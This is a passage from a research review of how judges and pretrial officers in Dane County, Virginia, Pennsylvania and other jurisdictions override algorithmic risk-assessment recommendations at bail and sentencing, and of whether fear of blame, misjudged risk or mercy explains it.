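In the mid-Atlantic city, about 90 per cent of judges did worse than the tool. The most important difference from Dane County is how the researchers defined an error. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the tool at equal release rates, while Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations as officials had written them. Those recommendations called for cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, and the judge set it in about 25 per cent.

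An invented example shows how one set of decisions can pass the Dane County comparison and fail the other. Of 100 defendants, 60 have low scores, each with a 10 per cent risk, and 40 have high scores, each with a 30 per cent risk. Officials recommend cash bail for all 40 defendants with high scores. The judge sets cash bail for ten people from each group.

| | Cash bail | Missed risks | Needless bail | Wrong decisions |
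|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 40 | 6 | 28 | 34 |
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Tool, limited to 20 high scorers | 20 | 12 | 14 | 26 |

The judge in this example makes fewer wrong decisions than the recommendation would have, and so is right to reject the officials' cut-off. But using the score to choose the same number of people for cash bail would have led to even fewer wrong decisions, because the score identifies risky defendants more accurately than the judge does.

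The Dane County result is therefore stronger evidence against the recommendation than against the score. To test the score more fairly, researchers could raise the cut-off until the tool recommended cash bail in 25 per cent of cases, then compare its recommendations with the judge's decisions again. Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows this because it can evaluate any rule that researchers can apply to the case records.

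The courts also differed in ways that could have made Dane County's judge more accurate. In Dane County, a prosecutor and a public defender took part in every hearing, whereas prosecutors almost never attended in the mid-Atlantic city. The defence lawyer could tell the judge about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, none of which the PSA uses. The mid-Atlantic city also had its own formula, which may have suited its defendants better than the PSA, a national tool, suited Dane County's.

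The choice of outcome also affects the comparison. Only 5 per cent of Dane County's defendants had a new violent offence, so by that measure nearly all cash bail is needless and the stricter decision-maker is bound to look worse. Angelova and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing decision-makers at the same release rate.

About 10 per cent of the 62 judges in the mid-Atlantic study did better than the tool, and Hanson may resemble that minority. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results across the wider research comparing people with algorithms, so neither court should be treated as representative of all the others.

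### What the trial leaves open about motive

Fear of blame is a poor explanation for this judge's overrides. When he was shown the tool's recommendation, 162 of his overrides were lenient and 70 were harsh. In the mid-Atlantic city, most lenient overrides involved bail that the defendant paid, but in Dane County every one was a signature bond, so the judge meant to release the defendant. He also overrode the tool openly. Greiner and colleagues report that Hanson ordinarily mentioned the PSA when announcing a decision, and that a court employee often brought it up if he didn't. However, he usually granted a signature bond when the prosecutor agreed to one, and that agreement may have partly protected him from blame.

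Hanson told the researchers that he paid more attention to the scores than to the recommendation, which he suspected came from a debate about community standards rather than from evidence. He called the PSA "the best tool I have" and said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect. He seems to have trusted the risk estimates but had a different threshold for release from the officials who wrote the recommendations.

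The trial can't show why Hanson agreed with the recommendations more often when he saw them. The printout combined the scores, the recommendation and a criminal history, including pending cases that the prosecutor did not always know about. The lawyers could also use it in their arguments. Any of these could have produced the 5.6-point rise in agreement. The true effect may also be larger, because Hanson believed he had learned to guess some of the scores in cases without a printout.

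Randomly showing some judges the scores without the recommendation would separate the effects of the two. If agreement with the tool rose just as much among those judges, information about risk would be enough to explain the change. If it rose more among judges who also saw the recommendation, they might be following it for protection from blame, but they might also be following it out of respect for official policy, as in Kentucky.

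Randomising whether the recommendation is made public would test the reputation explanation more directly. The judge and lawyers would receive the full printout in every case, and before each hearing the judge would learn whether a clerk was going to read out the recommendation after the decision. The information and arguments would be the same either way, and only the audience the judge expected to hear the recommendation would change. A judge who fears blame should make fewer lenient overrides when the recommendation will be read out, and one who wants to look skilled should make more overrides. A judge who has only misjudged the risk should decide the same way in both conditions.

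Such a trial would need roughly 7,600 cases to detect a change in agreement half the size of the one in Dane County, where the whole trial had about 4,700. It would also need many judges, because one commissioner's indifference to an audience is weak evidence of how a judge facing an election would behave.

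## Virginia and Pennsylvania: overrides at sentencing

Bail judges are generally supposed to consider only risk, but sentencing judges may also want to punish offenders as they deserve, deter others or show mercy. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, notes that the use of risk tools at sentencing has generally followed a theory called limiting retributivism. Under this theory, the seriousness of the crime sets the range of fair sentences, and the judge may consider risk when choosing within it.

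These extra aims make prediction mistakes harder to identify. At bail, the judge weighs p × M, the expected cost of misconduct, against D, the cost of detention. Sentencing adds a term, R, for the value the judge places on punishing this offender for reasons other than preventing new crimes. The judge imprisons the offender if

p × M + R > D

Suppose D is 1 and M is 2. A 45-year-old who stole from an employer for years has a 20 per cent risk of reoffending, and a 20-year-old shoplifter has a 40 per cent risk. The judge knows both risks but sets R at 0.7 for the older offender and 0.1 for the younger. R plus M times the risk is then 1.1 for the older offender and 0.9 for the younger. Only the first total exceeds D, so the judge imprisons only the older offender, who is less likely to reoffend. The ranking test would count this as a prediction mistake. Because R can differ between offenders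 and nobody records it, we can infer little about a judge's beliefs from sentences alone.

### Virginia's low-risk checkbox

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state also set a goal of keeping 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. Its new sentencing commission built a risk tool to select them, and courts across the state began using it in July 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied how judges used the tool.

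The tool predicts whether someone will be convicted of another felony within three years. It covers people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who have no violent convictions and who would get jail or prison under the state's ordinary sentencing guidelines. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for age, sex, employment, marital status, criminal record and the current offence. Being under 30 adds 13 points, which is more than the nine added for having served five or more earlier terms in jail or prison.

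If the total is below a cut-off, the officer ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. The recommendation is for diversion, which means probation or another sentence outside jail, or a shorter jail term for someone facing prison. For anyone above the cut-off, the box stays empty and the ordinary guidelines apply. The judge can find the score on a later page, but without a probability of reoffending.

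Judges followed the recommendation to divert in 44 per cent of cases and made harsh overrides in the other 56 per cent. They also diverted 16 per cent of the people above the cut-off, for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. Prosecutors effectively made some of these decisions. Nearly nine in ten felony convictions in Virginia result from guilty pleas, and a plea agreement can specify the sentence, subject to the judge's approval.

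### Little change in prison or reoffending

Stevenson and Doleac first compared people just below the cut-off with people just above it, who had almost the same risk but no recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, as it did in Kentucky.

The tool also lost influence, as in Kentucky. The gap at the cut-off was widest in the first two years and afterwards was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted fell from 45–50 per cent in the early years to 35–40 per cent by 2017. The novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the tool and found that it didn't help.

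To measure the overall effect, the researchers compared sentences before and after July 2002 for people the tool covered, and subtracted the change for other felony offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in the *Online Appendix* to the published article, give these estimates:

| Outcome | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Jail or prison | +1.0 points | 0.8 |
| Sentence length | +4% | 2 |
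| New felony conviction within three years | +0.8 points | 0.5 |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero, although the tool was meant to reduce imprisonment. Judges shortened sentences by about 7 per cent for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk. But they lengthened them by about 10 per cent for the fifth with the highest, apparently because they treated an empty box as a warning.

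Moving jail time from safer to riskier people should have reduced reoffending, but there was no clear sign that it did. One reason may be that the tool predicted poorly. Its area under the curve was 0.58, lower than the values for the pretrial tools, so a judge who disregarded it lost little accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac built a machine-learning model that used much more information, and it reached only 0.59. They think these values are low partly because the people the tool covers are much alike, which makes them hard to rank.

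### Whom judges favoured

Stevenson and Doleac also looked for groups that judges treated differently from what the risk score would suggest. The table compares people with the same risk score, guideline sentence and judge, with the appendix's estimates converted to percentages.

| Characteristic | Difference in sentence length |
|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
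| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

These figures also adjust for the risk predicted by the researchers' own model, but this adjustment hardly changed them. Judges were therefore not simply reacting to warning signs in the records that the official tool had missed. They might still have had private information from outside the records, or false beliefs about risk. In their published article, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the pattern as "suggestive of alternative objectives".

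Some of the apparent favour may come from how the points add up. Suppose a 21-year-old and a 50-year-old have the same total, and 13 of the younger one's points are for age. The older one must have 13 more points from other things, such as past prison terms. A judge who gave age no weight would see a lighter record and give the 21-year-old a shorter sentence, without showing special mercy to the young. The same could be true of unemployment, which also adds points. Comparing defendants with the same guideline sentence removes part of this effect, because the guidelines account for the offence and the record. This effect can't explain the shorter sentences for women and married people, since the tool gives extra points to men and unmarried people.

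The longer sentences for Black defendants serve no lawful aim. The researchers' model used race as a predictor, so differences in the risk it could measure don't explain the gap either. As with the racial gap in the mid-Atlantic city, the cause could be stereotyping or fear of public anger. The tool did not noticeably change racial gaps across the state, but among the half of judges who responded to it most, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17 per cent relative to those for white defendants.

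### Leniency towards the young

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, Stevenson and Slobogin examine how these tools treat age. Young people are more likely to reoffend, but many people think they are less to blame for what they do. Virginia's judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert someone under 23 than an older person with the same score and guideline sentence, whether or not the box was ticked.

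Judges may not have known how often young offenders reoffend. If so, the tool should have corrected them. After courts adopted it, people under 23 became about 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older people. If judges had fully followed the tool, the increase would have been between 11 and 16 points in most of the researchers' simulations. Judges followed it only partly, which is hard to explain if they lacked only information. But a judge can't tell from an empty box that age was the reason, and Stevenson and Slobogin argue that risk algorithms obscure how certain factors affect the result. Judges could therefore have kept underestimating the risk that young people posed.

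Stevenson and Doleac think mercy is the better explanation. They point out that every state has a separate justice system for children and several have special provisions for young adults. With a tradition this strong, it would be surprising if judges spared young people only by mistake. But this is an inference from legal custom, because nobody recorded how likely the judges thought each young defendant was to reoffend.

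Some judges may instead have predicted that prison would make a young person worse. In a rough test of that prediction, people just above the cut-off, who were more likely to be locked up, were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below it to face a new felony charge within three years, and 6 points less likely within seven. The estimates for people under 23 were similar but too imprecise to be conclusive. Judges who spared young people to reduce crime over those years may therefore have been mistaken, but those who did so because young people were less to blame were not relying on a prediction.

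Concern for reputation is the weakest explanation for this leniency. A judge who feared blame would be strictest with the people most likely to reoffend. Judges who diverted someone without a ticked box also had to give a written reason for departing from the guidelines. But these were drug, theft and fraud cases, and few newspapers would report a new shoplifting charge. Judges may therefore have felt free to be lenient, though low publicity would not have given them a reason to be lenient.

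Leniency toward young defendants can't explain the harsh overrides, which were the main reason the tool failed to reduce imprisonment. Stevenson and Doleac estimate from a simulation that if judges had kept everyone with a ticked box out of jail and prison, the share of eligible offenders locked up would have been about 19 percentage points lower. Most people with a ticked box were not young, because the tool rated older defendants as low risk far more often. Judges may have thought these offenders deserved jail, or may have had nowhere else to send them. Stevenson and Doleac cite research by Garrett and colleagues suggesting that Virginia's judges diverted more low-risk offenders in counties that had alternatives such as mental health treatment.

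### Judges who answer to the legislature

Fear of blame could also have contributed to the harsh overrides, but Virginia's judges don't face voters. The state legislature appoints them by majority vote, and every eight years a legislative committee interviews them and the legislature votes again. Since 2009, this review has formally considered how closely a judge follows the sentencing guidelines.

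The review gave judges little reason to divert anyone. A recommendation to divert an offender widened the range of sentences that counted as compliant, but the ordinary guideline sentence still counted. A judge could therefore send a low-risk offender to jail and remain compliant without writing an explanation. If the judge diverted the offender and a serious crime followed, a legislator might ask about it at the judge's next interview. If career pressure influences overrides in Virginia, it therefore favours harsh ones, but Stevenson and Doleac did not test whether judges made more of them as reappointment approached.

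The best evidence of reputational cover in Virginia comes from a separate tool for sex offenders, which Stevenson and Doleac describe in the 2019 version of their paper. From July 2001, a high score raised the upper limit of the guideline sentence by 50, 100 or 300 per cent. A low score left the guideline sentence unchanged, so under the rules the tool could only make sentences longer. But among people convicted of rape, the share sent to jail or prison fell by 5 percentage points after the tool was introduced, and sentences became about 24 per cent shorter.

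Stevenson and Doleac call their explanation the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender featured in political attack ads in the 1980s. A low score gives the judge a second opinion to cite if a lenient sentence turns out badly. Several judges suggested this explanation to them during the research.

They find it less likely that judges learned from the tool that sex offenders were safer than the judges had thought, because it only ranks offenders and gives no probabilities. But a judge who assumes that every rapist is very dangerous could still learn from a ranking that a particular one is among the least dangerous, and shorten the sentence for that reason alone. The tool may also have protected prosecutors more than judges, since prosecutors in Virginia face voters every four years and negotiate many of the sentences that judges approve.

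### Why Pennsylvania's judges ignored their tool

In Pennsylvania, judges do stand for election, and the state has had a sentencing tool since July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal judges about the tool, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission.

The tool adds up points for age, sex, criminal record and type of offence to give a score between 0 and 18. After years of public criticism, the commission decided not to show judges the score. Instead, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to order a pre-sentence report, a background investigation that might reveal a good candidate for an alternative to prison. A judge overrides this recommendation by not ordering the report, whatever sentence follows.

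Almost all the judges ignored the label. Only two consulted it regularly, and neither could remember a case where it affected whether they ordered a report. The commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

The most common reason was that the judges didn't find the tool useful. They had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half didn't find the reports helpful. Many also knew little about the tool. One, who didn't believe that the county used it, phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Others objected that a low-risk defendant might have to wait in jail for a report, which could take 60 days or longer.

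About half the judges worried that a formula would miss the defendant's humanity, and some worried about racial bias. Most said that the overall chance of reoffending was not central to their sentences, except for sex crimes. They cared more about whether a defendant was moving towards violence, had a job or used drugs. Sentencing overrides are hard to interpret because judges have these other aims and private information.

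Pruss does not report career worries among the judges' reasons, and quotes no judge as fearing an election, press coverage or a superior. Pruss also considered whether judges resisted the tool because managers might use it to monitor them, but found that nobody was using it that way.

This silence is only weak evidence that careers don't matter. Pruss's interview guide had no question about elections or the press, and few judges would volunteer that they sentence with voters in mind. Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached agreed to talk. But their account is easy to believe for this tool. A judge who doesn't know that a recommendation exists can't be misjudging its accuracy or ignoring it to avoid blame. The public would also be unlikely to notice whether a judge had ordered a background report.

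A few remarks are closer to a wish to show skill. One judge told Pruss they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Seven said they sentenced better than other judges, and a common view was that the tool might help less experienced colleagues. Weitzner's low-skill workers know that the algorithm is better than they are, but these judges seem to have believed they were better than the tool, and nobody was checking. That is closer to overconfidence, or to justified confidence if they were right.

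### Harsher sentences near elections

The best-known evidence of career pressure at sentencing also comes from Pennsylvania. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied about 22,000 sentences for assault, rape and robbery in the 1990s. They reasoned that voters notice sentences that seem too light more readily than ones that are too heavy, so judges would become harsher as an election approaches. Sentences did become longer, and Huber and Gordon attributed at least 1,800 years of imprisonment to the effect.

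Studies of Washington and Kansas found the same pattern, and it began to look universal. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, checked this with records from ten states. They reproduced the earlier results for Pennsylvania and Washington, but of the eight additional states, only North Carolina had such a cycle. (By the time of their next version, *Rules Versus Norms* (Dippel and Poyker, 2021), other researchers had also studied North Carolina, so it refers to seven new states, none with a statistically significant cycle.)

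Dippel and Poyker measured how far each judge was through a term, from 0 just after an election to 1 on the day of the next, and tested whether sentences for serious violent crimes rose as the next election approached. They found that the best predictor of such a rise in a state was whether its sitting judges tended to face challengers. Lawyers and judges told them that in some states running against a sitting judge is "frowned upon", so judges there have little to fear from an election, whatever the formal rules.

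The link to competition makes sense, but ten states are too few to establish it firmly. Challengers ran in 38 per cent of judicial elections in North Carolina and 32 per cent in Washington, but also in 37 per cent in Tennessee and 33 per cent in Kentucky, where there was no clear cycle. Pennsylvania is also hard to square with the link, because its established judges serve ten-year terms and then face only retention elections. A modest cycle could also have gone undetected in the smaller samples, such as the one from Georgia, which had about 2,400 serious cases.

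Virginia is a useful comparison because its judges never face voters. Sentences there did not rise as reappointment approached, and if anything fell slightly. The legislature almost always reappoints its judges, so they may feel little career pressure.

The most convincing study comes from North Carolina, where judges move to a different location every six months. *Electoral Sentencing Cycles* (2023) reports that felony sentences rose as elections approached only when judges were sentencing in the district that elected them and the election was contested. The same judges' sentences did not change significantly elsewhere. A judge's beliefs about risk and deserved punishment should be the same in both places, so this is strong evidence that judges were trying to please voters.

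These studies measure sentence length but don't compare it with a risk score or a recommendation based on one, so they don't measure overrides. A judge who becomes harsher before an election might be overriding lenient recommendations more often or harsh ones less often. The election study in the mid-Atlantic city could distinguish between these, but only for bail.

### Joining the two kinds of evidence

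The missing study would need a state where judges face challengers, a tool that recommends leniency below a cut-off, and records that show the judge and the score. Virginia has such a tool but does not elect its judges, while Pennsylvania's elected judges ignore the tool they have. Washington may be worth investigating because its sentencing varies with the electoral cycle, and Stevenson and Doleac list it among the states that use risk assessment at sentencing.

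Researchers could then compare people just below and just above the cut-off, both early in a judge's term and shortly before a contested election. Suppose that early in the term, judges divert 40 per cent of people with a recommendation and 30 per cent of people without one. If judges fear blame and a recommendation protects them from it, diversion should fall much further before the election for people without one, perhaps to 20 per cent, than for people with one, perhaps to 37 per cent. If judges fear blame but a recommendation doesn't protect them, diversion should fall by similar amounts for both groups. If overrides come only from misjudged risk or settled views about mercy, neither rate should change.

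This comparison would cover only people near the cut-off. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, studied recommendations across the whole range. Officials in Maryland worked out guideline sentences by hand, and about one worksheet in ten contained a mistake, so offenders with the same record and offence could receive different recommendations. If the mistakes were accidental, any difference in their sentences shows the effect of the recommendation itself.

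For drug offences, this effect was about half as strong as the overall correlation between recommendations and sentences suggested, because judges would often have chosen similar sentences without the recommendations. For violent offences, judges responded more to recommendations that were mistakenly low than to those that were mistakenly high. They may have used low recommendations as cover to be lenient with less risk of blame. Or they may have thought the guidelines for violent crime too harsh and welcomed a reason to go lower.

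The same approach could work for risk tools that staff score by hand. Suppose the cut-off is 10 and a clerk mistakenly scores a defendant two points too low. An error that turns an 11 into a 9 changes both the score and the recommendation, while one that turns an 8 into a 6 changes only the score. Judges who care only about risk should respond about equally to both errors, provided they look at the score. A much larger response to the first would show that the recommendation itself affects judges, and researchers could check whether that extra response grows before a contested election. They would first need to rule out deliberate errors, since a sympathetic officer could leave out two points.

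## What judges say about their overrides

Researchers can also ask judges why they override. Pennsylvania's sentencing judges mostly said that their tool wasn't useful, and they did not bring up their careers. The survey of 28 judges in the mid-Atlantic city had no question about the press or re-election.

Judges who misjudge risk don't know it, so they can't give the mistake as their reason for an override. Judges who detain people to avoid bad publicity may know it, but saying so means confessing to something judicial ethics forbids. If judges mention neither reason, that is therefore little evidence against either. A judge who volunteers a fear of blame is more believable, because the admission reflects badly on the judge, but it doesn't show how many decisions the fear changed.

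### Bail judges in four counties

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges handling first bail hearings in four large urban counties, one each in the Northwest, Midwest, South and West. Esthappan also interviewed 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwest county's bond court.

Judges relied on the scores most when they were short of time or facts. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said if he came into court unprepared, he would open the file and go straight to the number. Judge Williams found only very high and very low scores helpful.

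Some judges set scores aside because they doubted the tool. Judge Williams worried that defendants gave unreliable answers in interviews, and that the tool put too much weight on unemployment or an unfinished education. Judge Garcia described a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 gram of crack, whose high score came with a recommendation for maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. She rejected the recommendation because the score reflected a long criminal history. Judges can be right or wrong about a tool's accuracy. For example, all four counties' tools already counted age, so a judge who discounts an older defendant's score may be counting age twice.

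Many judges also weighed scores against their own moral view of the charge. Judge Garcia called guns with extended magazines, which hold more ammunition than usual, "straight up killing machines". Months after the interview, Esthappan watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing a client's low score. She detained the client, saying that the nature of the charge outweighed the score. She may have thought the weapon made this defendant more dangerous than the score indicated, which would be a use of private information. Or she may have thought that anyone who carries such a weapon belongs in jail, which is not a lawful reason at a bail hearing. Fear of a headline could have led to the same decision, but she had expressed the same view in private months earlier, so she was probably not just reacting to that week's news.

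Other judges talked about blame directly. Judge Jones said the "worst nightmare" was releasing someone on a lower bond who then hurt somebody. Judges in the South county had a rule of thumb, named after the local newspaper, to avoid decisions that could put them in the next day's edition. Esthappan's sample questions are about the scores and how judges use them, so the judges seem to have brought up the press themselves.

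Judge Hall came closest to describing the use of a score to protect his reputation. He said that when a victim wants someone locked up, he sometimes cites the score to justify not doing so. His example fits Kentucky, where a recommendation made leniency easier. In the Midwest court, judges usually opened by saying that a statistically validated tool guided their decisions. When a score was politically inconvenient, they said they were deciding "despite" the score and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

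Esthappan concludes that judges suffer politically for lenient overrides that go wrong but not for harsh ones. The interviews make this believable, but Esthappan acknowledges that they don't measure how this affects who gets released. Scrutiny can also make judges prepare more carefully. Judge Thomas claimed to do so out of concern that people would think the judge wasn't paying attention, not out of concern for what the public thought of the decisions. This extra effort could also explain part of the election effect in the mid-Atlantic city.

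Elections may not be the main source of the pressure either. Judges stood for re-election in the South and West counties, but judges in the Northwest and Midwest counties, where bail reform was a heated local issue, seemed more worried about how the scores looked politically. This comparison is only suggestive because there were just five to eight judges per county.

### Thinking aloud

Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, asked eight judges in two states to talk through invented bail cases as they read them. All eight already worked with the PSA. They looked first at the seriousness of the charge and the violence flag, then scanned the defendant's record for anything unusual, and then turned to the recommendation. One judge said that people charged with sexual offences would probably be held whatever the tool recommended. Another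 never looked at the recommendations in court and thought the tool was not valid for domestic violence cases.

One judge misunderstood a risk score without realizing it. The defendant was young, had no record and scored 2 for risk of a new arrest. The judge objected that the defendant had only one charge, as if the score counted current charges instead of predicting future arrests. Yacoby and colleagues think the defendant's age explains the score. Because the judge blamed the tool, a researcher who only tallied stated reasons would have recorded this as distrust of the algorithm.

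Another judge misunderstood the training, believing that trainers had asked judges to follow the PSA while researchers evaluated it. One of the study's authors, who attended the training, recalls the trainers saying only that nobody could evaluate the tool if judges never followed it. In court data, a judge who follows a recommendation out of a mistaken sense of duty would look the same as one who follows it to avoid blame.

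A third judge, much like Judge Williams, accepted the recommendation when the score was 1 or 6 and studied the individual facts when it was 3, 4 or 5. The New York results suggest this habit is sensible, because judges there made their clearest errors at the two extremes.

Yacoby and colleagues also showed the judges how changing one fact, such as a missed court date, would change the recommendation. The judges at first mistook these hypothetical changes for real ones, and ignored them once they understood that they were hypothetical. Explaining a formula may therefore do little to correct a judge's beliefs about it.

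None of the judges' quoted remarks mentions elections or the press. But the defendants in the exercise were invented and couldn't commit a crime that ended up in the news, so the judges had much less reason to fear bad publicity. Yacoby and colleagues also warn that people describe their own thinking poorly and tend to underestimate how much an algorithm influences them. Judges may also play down that influence to protect their professional standing.

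### Intuition before the score

If judges decide by intuition, they may come up with their reasons afterwards. DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues (2021), in *The Intuitive-Override Model*, interviewed judges in three cities that had adopted the PSA early. They used a model by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich in which judges mostly make quick, intuitive decisions but can check them by deliberate reasoning. The "override" in the title is this check on intuition, whereas elsewhere in the debate it means rejecting a recommendation. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could prompt the check.

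Their interviews show how hard that may be. The judges who liked the PSA most tended to see it as confirming decisions they had already reached, and as more useful to less experienced colleagues. One judge found it hard to accept that someone charged with burglary was safe to release, despite the data. Another estimated that judges are right 50 per cent of the time, the tool 60 per cent, and the two together about 80 per cent. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges who had the tool did worse than the tool would have done alone. A judge who believes the 80 per cent estimate will often override the tool in good faith, and each override may be a prediction mistake.

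DeMichele and colleagues used the model to interpret the interviews but did not test it. They also could not compare what judges said with how often those judges followed the tool, because the courts kept no consistent records. In an earlier national survey that Esthappan cites, 79 per cent of judges said their decisions always or often matched the recommendations. Kentucky's judges overrode about half of the recommendations they received, so such survey answers mean little without records for the same judges.

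The model doesn't support misjudged risk over fear of blame as the explanation for overrides. A judge with a bad feeling about releasing someone may not know whether it comes from imagining the crime the person could commit or the headline that would follow.

### Officers who override first

Some departures from the formula happen before the judge sees the case. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work in the pretrial system, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial tool is separate from its sentencing tools. An officer interviews the defendant in jail and works out a risk level, which a state chart combines with the charge to give a recommendation. The officer can override the recommendation with a written explanation, but state guidelines limit overrides to 15 per cent of cases.

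Officers can also change the facts that go into the score. Two officers in the same agency defined employment differently, one requiring 20 hours of work a week and the other 30. Another officer reported changing answers about work or drug use in borderline cases to see whether the recommendation changed, and sometimes keeping the change if it seemed legitimate.

Some of these officers spoke more openly about blame than the judges did. One would not recommend bond for people accused of child sex offences because of "the optics of the charge", even though such defendants often had no record. Another opposed release in rape cases because the agency could be blamed if the defendant raped someone else, and preferred to "let the judge override me". After prosecutors made officers feel personally to blame for the tool's advice, one agency printed a disclaimer on its reports saying that the computer,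 not the staff, had produced the recommendation.

Other officers had different motives. One overrode recommendations to release homeless people who used heroin daily, fearing that they would die. The tool predicts missed court dates and arrests, so this officer could accept its estimate and still think jail was safer for them.

These early changes make it harder to count judges' overrides. Suppose a formula recommends release for 100 defendants and an officer changes ten of them to detention. The judge then detains eight of the ten and four of the other 90. The judge made 12 harsh overrides compared with the formula, but four harsh overrides and two lenient ones compared with the report that reached the courtroom.

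The override rates in the mid-Atlantic city imply that roughly three in ten harsh overrides there followed an officer's warning. If some of these officers were as worried about blame as those in Virginia, a judge may have sincerely believed a warning that an officer wrote to protect themselves. The judge would then have misjudged risk because of the officer's concern for reputation.

### Blaming the law and being blamed

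Judges also explain their decisions in open court. Albright mentions New York City judges' habit of blaming the law when they release defendants, and Law & Crime's *NY Judge Calls Criminal Justice Reforms 'Stupid,' Rolls His Eyes in Court* describes an example. Justice Maxwell Wiley called releasing a man accused of burglary "against all common sense and wisdom" but released him. "The law is stupid," Wiley said, "but I have to follow it."

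These remarks are weaker evidence of reputational cover than they seem, because they concern legal requirements rather than a tool's recommendations. The Center for Court Innovation (2021) explains that New York's reformed law presumes release and bars judges from setting bail on the grounds that they think someone is dangerous.

The Associated Press (2020) reported that another New York judge, Marcelle, was concerned about judges' discretion and questioned whether the new law intruded on the courts. Marcelle required $100 bail from a man who was charged with a driving offence and had missed court dates before. The defendant's lawyer said he could not afford it. Marcelle could have released him and blamed the legislature. But requiring bail is also the safer choice for a judge's reputation, so the case isn't evidence against fear of blame as a motive.

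The Milwaukee case that Albright cites concerns a prosecutor's bail request. In November 2021, prosecutors charged Darrell Brooks with domestic violence offences and asked for $1,000 bail, which a court commissioner set. Brooks paid it and, ten days later, drove through a Christmas parade in Waukesha, killing six people. According to TMJ4's *Waukesha suspect's assessment peppered with red flags*, the PSA had rated Brooks a high risk for both missing court and committing a new crime.

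The Milwaukee County District Attorney's Office said in a statement that its own bail request was "inappropriately low" and inconsistent with the risk assessment. The district attorney later told county officials that the assistant prosecutor had been overworked and had no access to the risk score, which was missing from the computer system. WPR, Wisconsin's public radio network, reported that the prosecutor had simply doubled an earlier bail of $500.

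So she didn't knowingly reject the tool, whether by misjudging the risk or to protect herself. The commissioner's reasons are unknown. FOX6's *Darrell Brooks trial* reports that he accepted the request even though the assessment rated Brooks a very high risk for new crime, and that the court record is lost. The case shows that after a disaster, a high score can count against the officials who released the defendant. Other judges could reasonably learn from that, but no one has shown that it changed their decisions.

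### Stated reasons and actual rules

Researchers can check judges' explanations by finding which facts best predict their decisions. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* does this for 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, using 22,361 cases from 2020 to the start of 2025. After a hearing, the magistrate chose between a personal bond and a secured bond, which requires money. Magistrates granted personal bonds in 17.5 per cent of cases.

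The researchers described each magistrate's decisions with decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and earlier warrants. They generated many trees that predicted a magistrate's decisions almost equally well, then removed the cases that all of these trees got wrong, about 18 per cent of the total. For each of 17 magistrates, a single tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions.

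Removing the hardest cases first makes the rules look better than they are. If a tree matches 85 per cent of the remaining cases and none of the removed ones, it matches only about 70 per cent of all the original cases. A rule that always refused a personal bond would match 82.5 per cent. The trees do more than always refuse, because they also did well on a measure that gives grants and refusals equal weight.

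The researchers read files from 100 of the removed cases and traced every case to form errors or facts missing from the data. This suggests magistrates were using private information. But the researchers relied partly on the magistrates' own written reasons, which have the same weaknesses as reasons given in interviews.

The outcomes of two similar cases matched about 76 per cent of the time when the same magistrate heard both, and about 55 per cent of the time when different magistrates did. These numbers are hard to interpret. So few personal bonds were granted that two cases picked at random from the full data would match about 71 per cent of the time. The 55 per cent is lower than that, so the sampled pairs may have had a different mix of outcomes.

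The table shows what each account of overrides would lead us to expect if two cases look alike in the data.

| Account | Same magistrate | Different magistrates |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction mistake: wrong weight on recorded facts | Same outcome | Differ if their errors differ |
| Prediction mistake: distraction by irrelevant details | Often differ | Often differ |
| Blame avoidance | Same outcome unless scrutiny changes | Differ if some are more exposed |
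| Showing skill, as in Weitzner's model | Often differ | Often differ |
| Useful private information | Differ when the unrecorded facts differ | Differ when the unrecorded facts differ |
| Lawful aims that the score omits | Same outcome if the data record the relevant facts | Differ if their priorities differ |
| Different release threshold | Same outcome | Differ for defendants between their thresholds |

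The table leaves out faulty tools because a tool's errors don't necessarily make judges inconsistent. The study did not compare decisions with a tool's recommendations, so it doesn't measure overrides. It also did not test whether magistrates' rules stayed the same over time. That test could have helped separate fear of blame from settled habits, because a magistrate who became stricter for a month after a scandal would look merely inconsistent in these results. Elections would affect these magistrates only indirectly, since the county hires them and they report to elected judges.

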